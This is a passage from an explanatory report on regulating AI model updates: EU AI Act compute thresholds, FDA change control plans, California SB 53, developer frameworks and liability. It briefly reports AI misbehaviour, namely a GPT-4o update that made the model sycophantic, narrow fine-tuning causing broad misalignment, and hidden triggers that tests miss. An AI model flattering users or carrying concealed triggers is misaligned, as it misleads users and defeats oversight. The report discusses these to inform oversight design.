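The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with outside suppliers of its tools, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, an exemption that could cover many of the packages in public tool registries.

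None of these duties applies yet. The amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

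According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems already in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment assistant that enters service in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt while its memory grows and its documents change, because its design arguably remains the same. The exemption also gives its provider a reason to avoid a redesign, even if it would make the system safer.

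### A third of the original compute

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the main pre-training run. Under an earlier draft, a developer's own changes could have created a new model, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version rules this out. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic therefore doesn't create a new model, though the developer must still keep the model's documentation current. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations,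 the developer must also assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at intervals and before key decisions. In either case, the developer doesn't need anyone's approval for the update.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing operations, or compute, used to train the original.

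For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is

(3 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 10²⁵

Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and a company fine-tunes it on one billion tokens. For many language models, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, counting repeats. The 6 is there because training takes about two operations per weight to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. This job uses 0.002% of the original compute and is almost 17,000 times too small to reach the threshold. The company would need about 17 trillion tokens to get there. The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30%, and an error of that size wouldn't matter here.

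If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it can use a third of 10²⁵ operations instead, or a third of 10²³ for a model without systemic risk. The draft rule was far stricter for large models. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*, it set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The company in the example would have reached that by training on five billion tokens. The Commission prefers a relative threshold because the same training data requires more compute on a larger model.

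A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, it may be unclear who modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The provider usually controls the weights of a closed model, even though the customer chose the training data.

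Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training on a narrow set of bad financial advice can cause broad misalignment, yet it uses far less than the threshold of a third of the original compute. Adding memory, documents or tools to a model uses no training compute. Conversely, a company might cross the threshold by teaching a model several new languages without making it noticeably more dangerous. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

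Regulators still have good reasons to use a compute threshold. A company can estimate the compute before training starts, and an official can check the arithmetic. Behavioural tests take longer, can miss a hidden trigger, and give different results depending on the questions. The threshold is also used only to decide who takes on a developer's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it is deliberately high so that most companies that fine-tune models escape those duties. That is a reasonable aim, but a low compute figure doesn't mean that a modified model needs no testing.

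The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since the compute test is only indicative, the Commission could in principle hold a company responsible for a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical software wanted to retrain their products without applying for permission every time. In 2022, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

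- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, both separately and together.

Suppose a program flags possible bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version catches at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of the healthy scans. Only versions that pass can go to hospitals without another application. Changing the program to find tumours as well would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

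The FDA reviews the tests and pass marks once, and the manufacturer then applies them to each change. Cursor also runs automatic tests before each release, but it sets its own pass marks. The EU has a similar exception for planned changes, but for most listed high-risk uses the provider assesses its own plan.

These plans suit a device with one purpose and answers that doctors can check. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything an update might affect. For example, a plan might allow more training on code and set pass marks for coding, but training on insecure code can lead a model to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Two updates that each pass their tests might also cause harm when combined, as the new weights and new memory did in the invented example of the shop's assistant.

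A company could still write a good plan for a narrow product built on a general model. The shop's plan might let staff change delivery times in the documents at any time, allow a new version of the courier tool after a set of test bookings, and require a new review for any tool that can move money.

The developer of a general model could use a plan to set minimum conditions for routine updates, such as drift limits and a saved checkpoint for rollback. An update with new abilities or an unexpected test result would need a full evaluation. The plan would save time on routine updates, but meeting its conditions wouldn't show that the model was safe for every use.

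### California's SB 53 and the developers' own rules

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a series of updates could bring a model above the threshold.

These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report is due before or at the same time as the release (Mayer Brown, 2025). This duty is already in effect, but it requires only disclosure, not state approval of the model.

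SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. The law sets no numerical test, so a developer could reasonably decide that adding a memory feature doesn't count because the model itself is the same.

An older California law covers more kinds of change. According to the summary in CalMatters' copy of the SB 53 bill, developers of generative AI systems and services must publish documentation about their training data before release and before each substantial modification. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including fine-tuning. Adding a powerful new tool might therefore qualify, but documentation about training data would reveal little about what the tool does.

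Some developers' safety frameworks have had more specific triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered new frontier models, smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in ability, and significant changes in how OpenAI offered an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major new features. A memory feature or a new tool could have triggered a reassessment, but only if OpenAI judged that its earlier safety reports no longer applied.

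The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting the most out of a model. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. A deadline like this can catch the combined effect of many small changes, but it won't catch a bad update in the first week. Developers revise these policies, so anyone relying on a trigger should check the latest version.

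Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most advanced models should update their safety reports if a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to additional tools.

None of these triggers is designed to cover one user's saved note or one company's edited document. Developers can't assess every such change because there are far too many, and many are private. The organisation that uses the model will usually have to check them itself.

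### Who is responsible for what a model learned

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, describes a problem that would arise if ordinary use could change a model's weights. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting product for some time and unintentionally changes the model so that it illegally discriminates against clients.

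Any of the three could arguably be held liable. The agent caused the change but probably had no way to foresee or detect it. The software company adapted a general model to an industry with particular risks. The developer has the most expertise but didn't control what happened later. The companies that build frontier models now usually understand them best and control what they can do, so they are natural targets for regulation. Wilf-Townsend worries that continual learning would shift some of that control to users who know much less.

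Under the EU's rules, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that role. If the agent's use of the product counted as such a modification, the agent's firm would take on duties it is poorly equipped to carry out. If the software company had planned for this learning in its conformity assessment, it would remain the provider. These duties concern compliance, and a court might divide the cost of compensating clients differently.

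Continual learning would also weaken two common ways of regulating AI. If every user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users, and a test before release would reveal little about most of them. Rules about a developer's internal practices would not cover important changes that happen after the developer finishes its work. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspections of individual copies, or limits on how developers let their models change. Monitoring individual copies could seriously invade users' privacy.

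The provider may lose less control than this suggests when it hosts the model. It still runs the software that turns conversations into updates, and it can test each update and keep old checkpoints. It shouldn't escape responsibility just because a user supplied the data. A fair division would make each party responsible for the steps it controls. The developer would answer for the learning process, the software company for tests specific to insurance, and the agent for deliberate misuse or ignored warnings. Responsibility would be much harder to divide this way if the agent's firm had downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers.

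Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that these predictions are speculative and that continual learning may never arrive, or may be little more than better memory. But memory can already create a smaller version of the problem. An insurance assistant with frozen weights could save a biased note about a neighbourhood and treat later clients unfairly because of it. An investigator could at least read that note and, with good records, find out who or what wrote it.

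### Matching the oversight to the update

A full evaluation of every update would be expensive and would delay urgent fixes. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's website about research by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposes three levels of oversight:

- Updates that add capabilities or features, or bring a model to new platforms, would need a comprehensive risk assessment.
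- Minor performance improvements and updates to developers' tools would need a simpler assessment or none.
- Regulators would encourage updates that improve safety.

This proposal covers some changes that don't alter the weights, since the article gives web search as an example of a new feature. It would also require standard documentation for all model changes and monitoring of their effects over time. The researchers suggest the same approach when another company fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools, and that company would take on some of the responsibility.

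The researchers examined 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI announced between October 2023 and January 2025. They judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. The 61.1% figure is broad because it includes releases on new platforms, and it doesn't show that most updates did harm. If every update in that group had needed a comprehensive assessment, each company would have done about one a month. That seems feasible for a large developer, but assessing every update this way would be impossible for a model that changes every few hours.

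The study could include only changes that companies had announced, so it missed silent updates. A rule based on announcements would have the same gap unless companies had to report every change.

Choosing the right level before testing is also hard. OpenAI expected the effects of its GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it might well have classified the update as minor and skipped the tests that could have revealed the problem. Safety updates can have side effects too. For example, a new filter might block legitimate medical questions. Every update should therefore pass a short set of behavioural tests, and get a fuller assessment if the results are surprising. A developer could release an urgent security fix before testing it if it runs the tests immediately afterwards and can roll the fix back.

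Developers could also avoid a full assessment, deliberately or not, by making a large change in small steps. Drift limits would catch this if they covered the total change since the last full assessment. Regulators could require a new assessment after a fixed period, even if no single update seemed to need one.
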